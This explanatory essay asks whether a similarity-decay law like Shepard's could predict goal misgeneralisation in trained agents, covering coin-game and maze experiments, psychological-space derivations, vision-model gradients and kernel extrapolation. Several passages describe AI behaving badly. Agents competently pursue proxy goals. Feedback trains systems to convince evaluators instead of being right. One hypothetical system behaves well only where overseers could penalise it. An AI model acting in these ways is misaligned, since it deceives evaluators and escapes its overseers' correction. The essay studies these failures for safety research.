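# Does generalisation fade with distance from training data, and does that predict when learned goals go wrong?

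## What the question is: distance, generalisation and learned goals

A machine learning system generalises when it applies what it learned from its training examples to inputs outside them. Generalisation can go wrong even when the system keeps its skill. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level and only the coin earned a reward. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently.

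A person or animal that learns a response to one stimulus also gives it to similar stimuli, but less as the similarity decreases. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that this decline is exponential. According to *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017), he meant the law to cover any intelligent agent anywhere, with distance measured in a "psychological space" where nearby points are things the agent treats as alike. If trained neural networks obey such a law, a developer might measure how far a new game level lies from the training levels and predict whether the agent will still go for the coin. Whether this would work depends on what exactly fades with distance.

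### The basic terms

The training distribution is the source of the training examples. In the coin game, it is a generator that builds a new level each time and always puts the coin at the right-hand end. A level with the coin in the middle is off-distribution because the generator would never produce it.

This two-way division is rough. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a LessWrong post by a former researcher on neural-network models of the brain, argues that how far an input lies from the data, and in which respects, matters more than which side of the division it falls on. The post's example is a network that learns to recognise forks from pictures of forks with three and five tines. A four-tined fork is new, but it sits between familiar cases. A six-tined fork of the usual material, seen from the usual angle, is unfamiliar only in its number of tines. A wooden fork with two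 tines, seen from below through a glass table, is unfamiliar in several respects. A notion of distance could put these cases in order, though the six-tined fork suggests that a single number may hide the dimension that matters.

Researchers often measure the distance between inputs by comparing the network's representations of them. A representation (or embedding) is the list of numbers, called activations, that a network computes internally for an input. Two cooking questions typically have closer representations than a cooking question and a piece of computer code.

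A policy is the learned rule a system uses to choose what to do. The coin agent's policy turns the picture on the screen into a move, and a language model's policy turns the text so far into the next piece of text. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that it earns more reward. When nobody can write the reward as a formula, developers often train a second network, a reward model, to supply it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical case in which programmers compare pairs of AI-written changes to a program, and a reward model learns from the comparisons which changes people prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the code-writing system to earn high scores from the reward model.

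Reward models can also be used outside their training distribution. Clymer (2023) considers developers who train a reward model only on requests that people can judge with confidence, such as one for a healthy grocery list, and then rely on it to generalise well to the rest.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward the designers trained for, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward the agent appears to maximise on new inputs. They define goal misgeneralisation as occurring when the environment changes and the agent still acts capably, but earns little of the intended reward because it appears to be optimising something else. To make "capably" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's recorded paths, one in which it optimises some reward function and one in which it mechanically follows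 a fixed rule. A case counts as goal misgeneralisation when the optimiser explanation gives the observed paths the higher probability on average and the intended reward is low.

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would fit any learning system, with or without a reward signal. They ascribe a goal to a system when its behaviour in some setting amounts to doing some task well, even if the system neither represents the goal internally nor desires it. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in a new setting still has the capabilities for the intended task, but its behaviour fits some other task instead of the intended one. Their provisional test for those capabilities is whether a little further tuning would bring out good performance on the intended task.

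The requirement about capabilities excludes a more ordinary kind of failure. In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated world has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it closely and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. Standing still would have scored about zero, so in this example competently following the wrong partner was worse than getting stuck.

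The reward in the sphere world was correct throughout, so this is not a case of reward misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates misspecification with an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. The feedback rewarded the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralisation, the training signal is correct on every training example, but more than one goal would have earned the same reward. A goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere is called a proxy goal.

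In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a model learned the wrong goal from correct feedback or the feedback itself was wrong. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training contained few harmful requests, so the feedback fitted "give an informative answer" as well as it fitted the intended goal. But they also point out that the raters were told to put helpfulness first. If the raters would have preferred the shoplifting advice, the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues rightly leave the case open, because the model's answer alone doesn't show what the raters would have rewarded.

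Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective during training but diverge from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet, since complex environments contain many proxies, but they do not guarantee that the agent learns the proxy. Langosco and colleagues expect that the proxy usually also has to be easier to learn than the intended objective, for instance because it uses simpler features or gives reward more often.

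### The objection to "misgeneralisation"

Some critics dislike the word "misgeneralisation" because it suggests that training data has one natural, correct continuation and that the network strayed from it. In the coin levels, "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" extend the training data equally well, and only a person who knows why the game has a coin in it would call one of them correct. *Broadening the training set for alignment* concedes in a footnote that the generalisation is poor relative to human hopes, but that the network always generalises correctly by its own internal standards. Critics make a related argument about evolution, that people who use contraception have not misapplied a concept of reproductive fitness, because no such concept guided their ancestors either.

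The usual reply is that "wrong" here has its everyday engineering sense, in which software is wrong if it does something other than what its programmer intended. The complaint from evolution is weaker against definitions that ascribe goals from behaviour alone, because those definitions don't require an inner concept to have gone wrong.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that whether behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation depends on what the designers intended. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem. They call this goal misgeneralisation if the designers wanted an agent that collects lines, but the same run would be a success if the designers wanted one that collects yellow things.

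The reply seems good enough to justify keeping the word. It also means that a theory based on distance must specify what the designers intended before anyone can use it to find where behaviour departs from the intended goal, because the distance between the gem and the yellow line depends only on the two objects and the network.

### Three claims inside one hypothesis

The idea that similarity could forecast such failures contains three separate claims:

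- The effect of training on an input weakens as the input's distance from the training data grows.
- The weakening follows a regular shape, such as Shepard's exponential, across different networks and tasks.
- That curve also shows where a system will stop pursuing the intended goal.

The claims about weakening and shape make up the similarity-decay law. The claim about goals applies that law and is the one with practical value for safety.

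OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests language models given an extra stage of training on stories about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. The two groups of models scored clearly differently on questions close to the stories, but mostly similarly on more distant tests of chat and multi-step tasks. This is consistent with the effect weakening with distance, but later reinforcement learning also weakened it, so distance was not the only cause. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures distance directly, in models that became broadly harmful after further training on narrowly harmful data. Answers were more harmful when the test prompt was closer to the centre of that data in the original model's representation, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

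A rank correlation uses only the order of the cases, so a straight line, an exponential and a stepped curve could all produce the same value. The result therefore supports the claim that generalisation weakens with distance, but doesn't show the shape of the decline. Finding the shape requires the generalisation gradient, which is the curve of response strength against distance. Carstensen (2025) examines these gradients in deep vision models and concludes that they extend Shepard's law to artificial systems. However, those gradients concern the similarity of images, and image models of this kind have no learned goals that could go wrong.

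### Why a curve of strength does not reveal the goal

Suppose the claims about weakening and shape are both true in their simplest form, so that at distance *d* from the training levels an agent keeps a fraction e^(−*d*) of its trained competence. One agent learned to go to the coin and another learned to go to the right-hand end. On the training levels they make the same moves and earn the same reward, and by assumption they share the same curve. Each keeps about 90 per cent of its competence at a distance of 0.1 and about 14 per cent at a distance of 2.

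In a level at distance 0.1 with the coin in the middle, one agent takes the coin and the other runs past it. The curve is identical for both agents, so even an exact reading of it could not have told them apart.

A developer who knew the curve would have expected both agents to act incompetently at distance 2, as they do, but this is a capability failure. Goal misgeneralisation requires skills that survive the move to new inputs, so it occurs at distances where training still has a strong effect. A developer who watches for it where the curve is low is therefore watching the wrong distances. An exponential also falls smoothly everywhere, so any cut-off between "goal intact" and "goal lost" would have to come from somewhere else.

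Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the underlying problem formally. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both on every distribution available for training. Suppose one goal is intended, the other diverges badly from it on some other distribution, and the training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training. They prove that the method may then return an agent that competently pursues the unintended goal on new distributions.

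Their example is an AI system that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from the judgements of a human engineer, who makes no mistakes on the training examples. "Report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would say" score the same on those examples. They give different answers only on code whose flaw is too subtle for the engineer to spot. Such code can be very similar to a training example by most ordinary measures, since a single wrong character may be enough to create the flaw.

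*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a more extreme possibility, in which a system with an undesired goal behaves well in training because it can work out that bad behaviour would be penalised. Such a system's behaviour would depend on whether its overseers were in a position to penalise it, and two situations can differ in that while being alike in nearly everything else. Overall distance from the training data would therefore be a poor guide to how such a system would behave, whether or not such systems are likely.

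These arguments establish that the wrong goal *may* emerge, but a sceptic can fairly answer that real training methods make some goals more likely than others. Shah and colleagues themselves expect that, in practice, a network's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) will make one goal much more likely than its rivals. Langosco and colleagues saw the same misgeneralised behaviour across several random starting points. So the claim about goals could still be true if these biases vary with similarity in some measurable way.

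In the yellow-line maze, the gem shares its colour with the trained goal and the red line shares its shape, so counting shared features gives a tie. Excluding runs in which the red line blocked its way, the agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in their own mazes, where shape tended to matter more than colour. A single curve of distance from the training data is not enough to predict the choice. That would require a separate gradient for each feature the agent might have learned to pursue, and an estimate of which gradient is higher at the new input.

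## Shepard's law: derivation and evidence

Shepard's proposal is partly about how to measure the distance between stimuli. Earlier psychologists had plotted responses against physical differences, such as differences in wavelength or frequency. The shape of the curve varied with the kind of stimulus, and sometimes responses did not fall steadily with distance. Tones an octave apart can sound more alike than tones slightly less than an octave apart, and red looks rather like violet although they lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, instead measured distance in a psychological space and found that responses declined roughly exponentially with that distance for many kinds of stimuli.

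### Recovering a psychological space

Nobody can observe a psychological space directly, so researchers infer it from behaviour. In a typical experiment, a person or animal learns a separate response for each of a small set of stimuli, and the experimenter counts the mistakes. Write p(b|a) for the probability that stimulus *a* draws the response that belongs to *b*. Shepard's measure of generalisation between the two is

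g(a,b) = √[ p(b|a) · p(a|b) / ( p(a|a) · p(b|b) ) ]

Suppose *a* and *b* each draw their own response 80 per cent of the time, while *a* draws *b*'s response 10 per cent of the time and *b* draws *a*'s 20 per cent of the time. Then *g* is about 0.18. The formula averages the two directions, which hides the fact that they often differ. Chater and Vitányi (2003) point out in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* that people tend to mistake complex things for simple ones more than the reverse, for instance when they remember an irregular street plan as a set of right angles.

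The next step is multidimensional scaling, a technique that Shepard helped to invent. Its "non-metric" form uses only the order of the *g* values, from the most similar pair to the least similar. An algorithm places one point per stimulus in a space with a few dimensions and moves the points until the distances between them match that order as closely as possible. The researcher then plots the original *g* values against these distances.

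This procedure assumes that similarity falls with distance, so a falling curve is not evidence that it does. The procedure doesn't assume the curve's shape, which can still emerge because the order of the pairs tightly limits where the points can go. For example, 20 stimuli in two dimensions have only 40 coordinates, but there are 190 pairs to put in order.

Chater and Vitányi consider the evidence for the law impressive. It covers people's confusions between speech sounds, between circles of different sizes and between colours, as well as pigeons' confusions between colours. They also note that the existence of a psychological space is controversial even for pure tones, and the psychologist Amos Tversky disputed the idea for similarity judgements in general.

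### The derivation in one dimension

Shepard also wanted to explain why the curve should be exponential. Suppose an animal eats a berry and falls ill. It assumes the berry belongs to a natural kind whose members are all harmful. The kind occupies a region of psychological space, which Shepard calls a consequential region. The animal knows that the region contains this berry, but not how large it is or where its edges lie. The probability that a second berry is harmful is therefore the probability that a region containing the first berry also contains the second.

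Suppose the berries differ along one dimension, such as hue, so the region is an interval of length *s*. The first berry is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval. A second berry at distance *d* to its right is also inside, unless the first lies within *d* of the right-hand end. The probability that the second berry is inside is therefore (*s* − *d*)/*s* when *s* is greater than *d*, and zero when *s* is smaller. For example, if *s* is 4 and *d* is 1, the probability is three quarters.

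The animal doesn't know *s*, so it has to average over the possible lengths. Suppose it gives them the probability density p(s) = m²s·e^(−ms), where *m* is a constant that sets the scale and the average length is 2/*m*. The average is

g(d) = ∫ from d to ∞ of [(s − d)/s] · m²s·e^(−ms) ds

The factor *s* cancels, which leaves m² times the integral of (s − d)·e^(−ms). Writing *u* for *s* − *d* turns this into

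g(d) = m²·e^(−md) · ∫ from 0 to ∞ of u·e^(−mu) du

The remaining integral equals 1/m², so g(d) = e^(−md) exactly. With *m* = 1, the second berry has a 61 per cent chance of being harmful at a distance of 0.5, 37 per cent at 1 and 14 per cent at 2.

This density has a justification apart from making the *s* cancel. Suppose the lengths of regions in the world follow the density m·e^(−ms), which is the maximum-entropy distribution (the one that adds the least information) for a positive quantity with a known average. A region's chance of containing a particular berry is proportional to its length, so among the regions that do contain the berry, the density is proportional to s·e^(−ms), as in the derivation. This agrees with the claim in Shepard and Kannappan's *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (1990) that a maximum-entropy prior gives exactly the exponential.

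The shape of the curve depends on the assumed distribution of interval lengths. The table compares three probability densities for the length of intervals that contain the first berry, each with an average of 2.

| Distance | Density s·e^(−s) | All lengths from 0 to 4 equally likely | Every interval exactly 2 long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
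| 2 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 |

The first two curves would be indistinguishable in noisy data, which is what Shepard and Kannappan mean when they say that the result depends remarkably little on the prior. If an animal knew the exact length, its generalisation would decline in a straight line with distance, but it is unlikely to know the length after eating one berry.

For every density p, the second derivative of g(d) is p(d)/d, which is never negative, so the one-dimensional curve can be straight or convex but can't start with a flat shoulder. A Gaussian curve, e^(−d²), has such a shoulder, so if generalisation turns out to be Gaussian, some other process must be producing it.

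The derivation also depends on Shepard and Kannappan's assumption of a space in which consequential regions are not, on average, stretched or squeezed in any direction or at any location. They credit natural selection with giving animals such a space, and compare this to the way a neural network learns a mapping from its inputs to its internal units. But the derivation does not guarantee that the learned mapping will produce such a space.

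A bigger difficulty in applying the law to trained networks is that the exponential is the right gradient for a learner that has met one example and knows nothing else. As the learner finds out which other stimuli have the consequence, Shepard and Kannappan expect the gradient to approach the actual probability of the consequence at each point. For a kind with sharp edges, generalisation should then stay level inside the kind and drop abruptly at its boundary. A network that has seen a million labelled images is much closer to that situation than to that of a learner with one example.

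### Several examples and the size principle

In 2001 the cognitive scientists Tenenbaum and Griffiths extended the theory to learners who see several examples. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* describes their model, in which the learner considers many hypotheses about which objects share a property. The probability that a new object has the property is the total probability of the hypotheses that include it.

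In Shepard's model, the learner considers only whether a hypothesis includes the example. Tenenbaum and Griffiths also assume that examples are drawn at random from the true set. Each object then has a 1 in 10 chance of being the example if the set has 10 members, but only a 1 in 100 chance if it has 100. The example therefore gives more support to smaller sets that include it. This is called the size principle. For *n* independent examples, the support for a set that includes them all is proportional to 1/(size)ⁿ.

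Suppose a learner starts out thinking that the small set and the large set are equally likely to be the true one, then sees examples that fall in both. After one example, the odds favour the small set by ten to one, and an object that belongs only to the large set has a 9 per cent chance of sharing the property. After three examples, the odds are a thousand to one and the chance is about 0.1 per cent. Without the assumption of random draws, the chance would have stayed at 50 per cent. So generalisation tightens as examples accumulate, even if the new object stays the same distance from the nearest example.

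The random-sampling assumption is doubtful in many settings, since a teacher or a developer usually picks examples for a reason. Navarro and Perfors have shown that the same weighting can arise without it if learners represent the world through features shared by objects that closely resemble one another. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* tests the weighting. Peterson and Griffiths took human similarity ratings and feature lists, estimated how much each shared feature contributes to similarity, and checked whether features common to fewer objects contribute more. The average correlation between the number of objects with a feature and the feature's weight (both on a logarithmic scale) was −0.43 across 15 categories of words and −0.63 across 17 other sets, mostly also of words. It was about −0.42 for five sets of photographs, with features taken from an image-recognition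 network. The correlation was nearly always negative, as predicted, but its strength varied a great deal, even between near-identical sets, and Peterson and Griffiths could not explain why.

*If Mathematical Psychology Did Not Exist We Might Need to Invent It* presents the law and its Bayesian extensions as a counterexample to the view that psychology has no theories that later work can build on. But if the Bayesian extensions are right, no single curve relates generalisation to distance from the training data, because the steepness depends on the number of examples and how widely they were spread.

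### Derivations from coding

Two other derivations of the exponential don't assume natural kinds. Chater and Vitányi doubt that a point in a space with a few dimensions can represent something like the plot of *Hamlet*, whose parts are related to one another, so they measure distance by the length of computer programs instead. Let K(b|a) be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that takes a description of *a* and outputs a description of *b*. The distance between *a* and *b* is K(b|a) + K(a|b). A black-and-white photograph and its negative are very close on this measure because a very short program turns either into the other, though a pixel-by-pixel comparison puts them as far apart as two pictures can be.

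The argument bounds the probability of confusion from above and below. An efficient code gives short codewords to likely outcomes, with a length of −log₂ p(b|a) bits. A program can therefore produce *b* from *a* by combining a description of the whole table of confusion probabilities, of length K(p), with the codeword for *b*. The shortest program, of length K(b|a), can't be longer than this, so p(b|a) is at most 2^(K(p) − K(b|a)). Almost all the responses that such a table generates have no extra regularity that would allow a shorter program, so for these p(b|a) is at least about 2^(−K(b|a)). Confusion therefore falls exponentially with program length, up to a constant factor, and putting this into Shepard's formula for *g* gives an exponential in the distance.

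Chater and Vitányi need very weak assumptions for this. Some computable process must approximate the confusion probabilities, and a fixed program must link each item to its stimulus and its correct response. The weakness is the constant factor, 2^K(p). If describing a perceiver takes a thousand bits, which is very few for a brain or a neural network, the upper limit is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the lower one. The theorem then barely constrains pairs that a short program could transform into each other. For this reason, and because no algorithm can compute K exactly, the result is better read as a statement of principle than as a curve to fit.

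Sims (2018) starts from efficient coding, treating perception as a channel that can carry only a limited amount of information, so some errors are unavoidable. By a standard result in information theory, the channel that minimises the average loss from errors confuses *a* with *b* with probability proportional to e^(−λc) times how common *b* is as a percept, where *c* is the loss from that confusion and λ grows with the channel's capacity. Sims has to assume that the perceiver is efficient in this sense and that psychological distance reflects the loss from mistakes. The efficiency assumption is plausible for an evolved eye but less obvious for a network that may have far more capacity than its task needs.

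Both of these derivations are about mistaking one thing for another, while Shepard's is about what to infer about a thing the learner can see is different. Chater and Vitányi acknowledge this difference, and call the question of why nearby things share properties much harder. The distinction matters for learned goals because an agent trained to reach a yellow line could tell a yellow gem from it without error and still go to the gem. A low rate of confusion would therefore not rule out generalisation from one to the other.

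### A network wired to follow the law

Shepard and Kannappan implemented the derivation as a small neural network. Its 20 input units stand for 20 stimuli in a row, such as tones of rising pitch. Hidden units are arranged in layers above the inputs, and those in higher layers receive signals from wider stretches of the row. Each hidden unit therefore represents one possible consequential region. A signal loses a fixed proportion of its strength at every layer, so wide regions count for less than narrow ones.

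When a response to a stimulus earns a reward, the learning rule strengthens the connection from every active unit to that response, in proportion to the unit's activation. A second stimulus can then trigger the response through the hidden units it shares with the first. Neighbouring stimuli share units in nearly every layer, while distant ones share them only in the upper layers, where the signal is weak.

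Training on stimulus 10 produced a response that fell exponentially on either side of it, and further training raised the curve without changing its shape. Rewarding stimulus 12 as well produced a second peak, and withholding the reward at stimulus 9 produced a sharp drop next to stimulus 10. When Shepard and Kannappan rewarded only a compact block of stimuli, the response approached 1 inside the block and dropped sharply to near 0 outside it, as the theory predicts for a well-informed learner.

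The simulation's connection weights were chosen to fall exponentially with height, so the exponential it produced is not independent evidence for the law. The simulation shows that a simple learning rule can carry out Shepard's inference in a suitably wired network, but not that ordinary training would produce that wiring.

In a further simulation, the connections between inputs and hidden units could change too, which makes it more informative about trained networks. The network learned ten responses in succession, all with the same boundaries between rewarded and unrewarded stimuli. It then learned an eleventh response to stimulus 10 alone, and this response fell more sharply at the old boundaries. Training had slowly changed the distances between stimuli in the network's representation, so distances measured before training may be a poor guide to how a network generalises afterwards.

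### Human judgements of natural images

Until recently, the evidence for the law came from small sets of simple stimuli. Even the timbres and vibration patterns in Sims's work came in sets of only 10 to 20. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, with 120 images of each. They analysed 605,019 human judgements, of which 214,200 were existing ratings of how similar two images are. The other 390,819 were new judgements of generalisation from 2,406 participants in the United States. They judged, for example, how likely the animal in one image was to have enzyme X132 if the animal in the other had it. The enzyme is fictitious, so participants could not rely on knowledge of biology.

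For each set of judgements, they used multidimensional scaling to place the images in a four-dimensional space, then fitted several curves to similarity against distance. The table gives the share of variance that an exponential and a straight line each explain.

| Images | Similarity, exponential | Similarity, straight line | Generalisation, exponential | Generalisation, straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
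| Animals | 0.854 | 0.784 | 0.522 | 0.500 |
| Fruits | 0.575 | 0.441 | 0.320 | 0.301 |
| Vegetables | 0.645 | 0.509 | 0.202 | 0.184 |

For similarity ratings, the exponential is clearly better than the line. A very flexible curve improved on it by less than 0.01 in every case, so there was little left for a more complicated shape to explain. A quadratic curve, which could have bent either way, came close to the exponential and bent the way the law requires. (Marjieh and colleagues call this shape "concave"; it is the convex decay of steep fall and long tail.)

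For generalisation judgements, which are closer to what the law describes, the exponential gains only about 0.02 over the line. Much of the unexplained variance is noise, since two halves of the vegetable ratings correlated at just 0.19. But even after correcting for noise, the exponential does little better than the line. Its correlations with the data are 0.95 for animals, 0.88 for fruits and 0.93 for vegetables, against 0.95, 0.86 and 0.90 for the line.

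The fitted exponentials also include a constant, so they need not fall to zero. For generalisation, they level off at 0.15 for animals, 0.28 for fruits and 0.38 for vegetables. These floors may come partly from the way Marjieh and colleagues converted ratings into probabilities, but "exponential" in this literature often means an exponential plus a constant. The constant would matter when extrapolating the curve to very unfamiliar inputs.

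For natural images, the results strongly support a convex decline in similarity with distance and weakly support one in generalisation. The space was derived from the same judgements that the curve describes, so the results do not show whether distances obtained in another way would predict those judgements.

### Distances inside vision networks

One way to avoid that circularity is to take the distances from a neural network, as Carstensen, Favila and Frankland did in *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard’s Universal Law of Generalization* (2025). They used 24 pretrained vision models from eight families. Some had learned to sort images into a thousand categories, some had learned to match images with captions, and some had learned from unlabelled images. The human data were similarity ratings for six sets of 120 images: the animals, fruits and vegetables again, plus cars, furniture and a mixed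 set.

They ran each image through a model and recorded the activations in its final hidden layer. For every pair of images in a set, they computed the cosine distance between the two images' activations, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. They sorted the pairs into 100 bins by distance, averaged the human ratings within each bin, and fitted four curves to the averages, testing each on data not used to fit it. Across models and image sets, the Gaussian explained 0.852 of the variance on average, the quadratic 0.836, the exponential 0.818 and the straight line 0.679.

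The same distances also explained about 87 per cent of the variance in psychological distances, which multidimensional scaling recovers from the human ratings. A pixel-by-pixel comparison of the images explained 8 per cent. Only one of the models, DreamSim, had been trained to predict human similarity judgements, and it did no better than the rest. These results are good evidence that the representations capture much of what makes two photographs look alike to people. However, the 87 per cent figure is for averages over bins, and Carstensen and colleagues report weaker fits for individual pairs.

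The agreement depends on the layer. In *Evidence for Shepard's Law in the Representational Spaces of Deep Vision Models* (2025), Carstensen, Frankland and Favila compared the gradient across the layers of one model, VGG11. Curves fit reliably much better than a straight line only in the last four hidden layers. Distances between word embeddings of the category labels, such as "tiger", also gave a convex curve but a much weaker fit, so the images' categories account for only part of the result.

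The models did worst on very similar pairs. For example, two different photographs of giraffes may lie further apart in a model's representation than their similarity to people would suggest. This error appeared in every model and every image set. It matters because we want distances to be accurate for small changes to familiar inputs, and because it makes it harder to choose between an exponential and a Gaussian.

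### Exponential or Gaussian decay

If the exponential and Gaussian curves both equal 0.37 at a distance of 1, then at a distance of 0.1 the exponential is 0.90 and the Gaussian is 0.99. At a distance of 3, the exponential is 0.05 and the Gaussian is about 0.0001. A system with Gaussian generalisation would therefore treat slightly unfamiliar inputs almost exactly like its training data, but its training would have almost no effect on how it treats inputs further away.

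Both exponential and Gaussian curves occur in human data. Chater and Vitányi cite many identification experiments with Gaussian curves, and plausibly suggest that the curve is Gaussian when people struggle to tell the stimuli apart and exponential when they can do so easily. Perceptual noise blurs the position of each stimulus, which rounds off the exponential's sharp peak. According to *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization* (Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022), Shepard similarly expected noise to turn the exponential into a Gaussian when training includes several similar stimuli and the test comes after a delay.

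This explanation doesn't transfer easily to the vision models, which usually represent an image the same way every time they process it. The misplaced pairs may be a better explanation. If a model puts very similar images too far apart, some pairs at moderate distances will have high ratings, giving the curve a shoulder that it lacks in people's own psychological space. Consistent with this, Carstensen and colleagues chose the exponential as the best fit when the distances came from human ratings of the same images.

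Whether the curve is exponential or Gaussian also depends on how distance is measured. For representations of equal length, cosine distance is proportional to the square of straight-line distance, so a curve that is exponential in cosine distance is Gaussian in straight-line distance. Carstensen and colleagues found that curved fits beat a linear fit on either measure, so their results are stronger evidence for a curved decline than for any particular formula.

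### Human similarity and network behaviour

In these experiments, the distances come from the network and the responses come from people. Nobody trained a network to respond in a new way to one image and then measured how far that response spread to others. Even if a network arranges photographs much as people do, a response trained into it could weaken linearly with distance, jump to distant images or stop at an arbitrary boundary. The gradients therefore extend Shepard's law to networks only in the sense that network distances can stand in for human ones.

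Rustom and colleagues came closer to measuring a network's own behaviour. They trained AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to sort 3,019 pictures into 15 kinds of animal. The animal was camouflaged in 1,825 of the pictures and clearly visible in the rest. They compressed the network's 15 category activations for each test image into a three-dimensional space, then plotted the activation for the correct category against the image's distance from a central point for that category.

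They first used the average position of the category's images as the central point. Activation then formed two branches, falling with distance along one and rising along the other. They next searched the space for a centre from which activation would only fall. From that point the decline was close to a straight line, unlike the curved decline in animals and people. For a network trained only on clear pictures, the camouflaged ones fell on the same line, mostly near the bottom. That network correctly classified 83 per cent of clear test images and 52 per cent of camouflaged ones.

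The method could have produced much of the order in this result, so it may not show orderly decay on unfamiliar inputs. Rustom and colleagues chose the centre because activation fell away from it. They also built the space from the same activations they then plotted, so moving through it in one direction amounts to lowering the category's activation. If they measured distance from the middle of the cluster, activation would be higher on one side and lower on the other, which would explain the two branches. If they measured it from the high-activation end, activation would fall in a nearly straight line whatever the network had learned.

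A fairer test would fix the distances in advance, train the network on a response to a few stimuli, and then record its response to all the others. Shepard and Kannappan did this with their 20 inputs, but their network already had the exponential built into its wiring.

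## What a trained network outputs far from its data

For some learning methods, a formula gives the response to every new input, so nobody needs an experiment to find the generalisation gradient. Kernel methods are the clearest case. A kernel K(x, x′) scores how alike two inputs are, and the prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its scores against the *n* training examples:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

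Training sets the weights so that the weighted sum gives the right value at each example. Suppose there is one example, with value 1, and the kernel is a Gaussian of width 1, so K = e^(−d²/2) at distance *d*. The weight is then 1, and the predictions at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01. This decay comes from the choice of kernel, so it isn't evidence about learning.

Even with this kernel, predictions don't always fall steadily with distance from an example. If we add a second example with value 0, one unit to the right of the first, the weights become 1.58 and −0.96. The prediction one unit to the left of the first example then rises from 0.61 to 0.83, and the prediction half a unit to the left is 1.08, higher than the value of 1 at the example itself. Far from both examples, the prediction still goes to zero, whether or not zero is a sensible answer there.

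### The neural tangent kernel

We can calculate how a small training step on one input, x′, changes a neural network's output for another input, x. The step changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the output at x′. Each weight change then moves the output at x in proportion to that weight's effect there. Multiplying the two effects for each weight and adding up the products gives the neural tangent kernel, which is calculated from the network rather than chosen.

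In most networks this kernel changes during training. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains that it stays almost constant in very wide networks with suitably scaled random starting weights and very small training steps. In these networks, the predictions after training match those of the kernel formula, so whether the effect of training fades with distance depends on the kernel's shape.

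Unlike a Gaussian kernel, the kernel of a network built from ReLU units can grow with distance from the training data. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In a network with one hidden layer and no constant terms, doubling the input x doubles both the output of every active unit and the effect of changing the weights that feed it, so the kernel between x and any training example doubles too. If the kernel between an input and a training example is 0.5, it is 5 for an input ten times as large in the same direction.

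The kernel falls as the angle between two inputs grows. A random hidden unit is active on both inputs with probability one half if they point the same way, one quarter if they are at right angles, and zero if they point in opposite directions. So the kernel has something like a generalisation gradient across directions, but the influence of training grows with distance along each direction.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that infinitely wide ReLU networks can produce outputs of unlimited size after training on certain finite datasets. It also proves that a single layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to mean zero and standard deviation one, keeps the outputs bounded for any dataset. The guarantee requires the network to be trained by gradient descent from random starting weights, because other weights can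 fit the data just as well and still give unbounded outputs.

Ziomek and colleagues tested the idea on proteins, training small networks to predict a structural measurement for proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms. All the networks explained 58 to 60 per cent of the variance on small proteins. On larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation explained about 50 per cent and the network without it explained 31 per cent. They acknowledge that limited outputs can still be wrong. In some tasks, continuing a trend would be the better guess.

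### Linear continuation

As an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, each ReLU unit eventually stays either active or inactive, and from then on the network's output follows a straight line. This is true of any ReLU network, but it doesn't establish how far out the line begins. Xu and colleagues prove that in very wide two-layer networks the slope approaches its final value quickly, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in predictions outside the training range.

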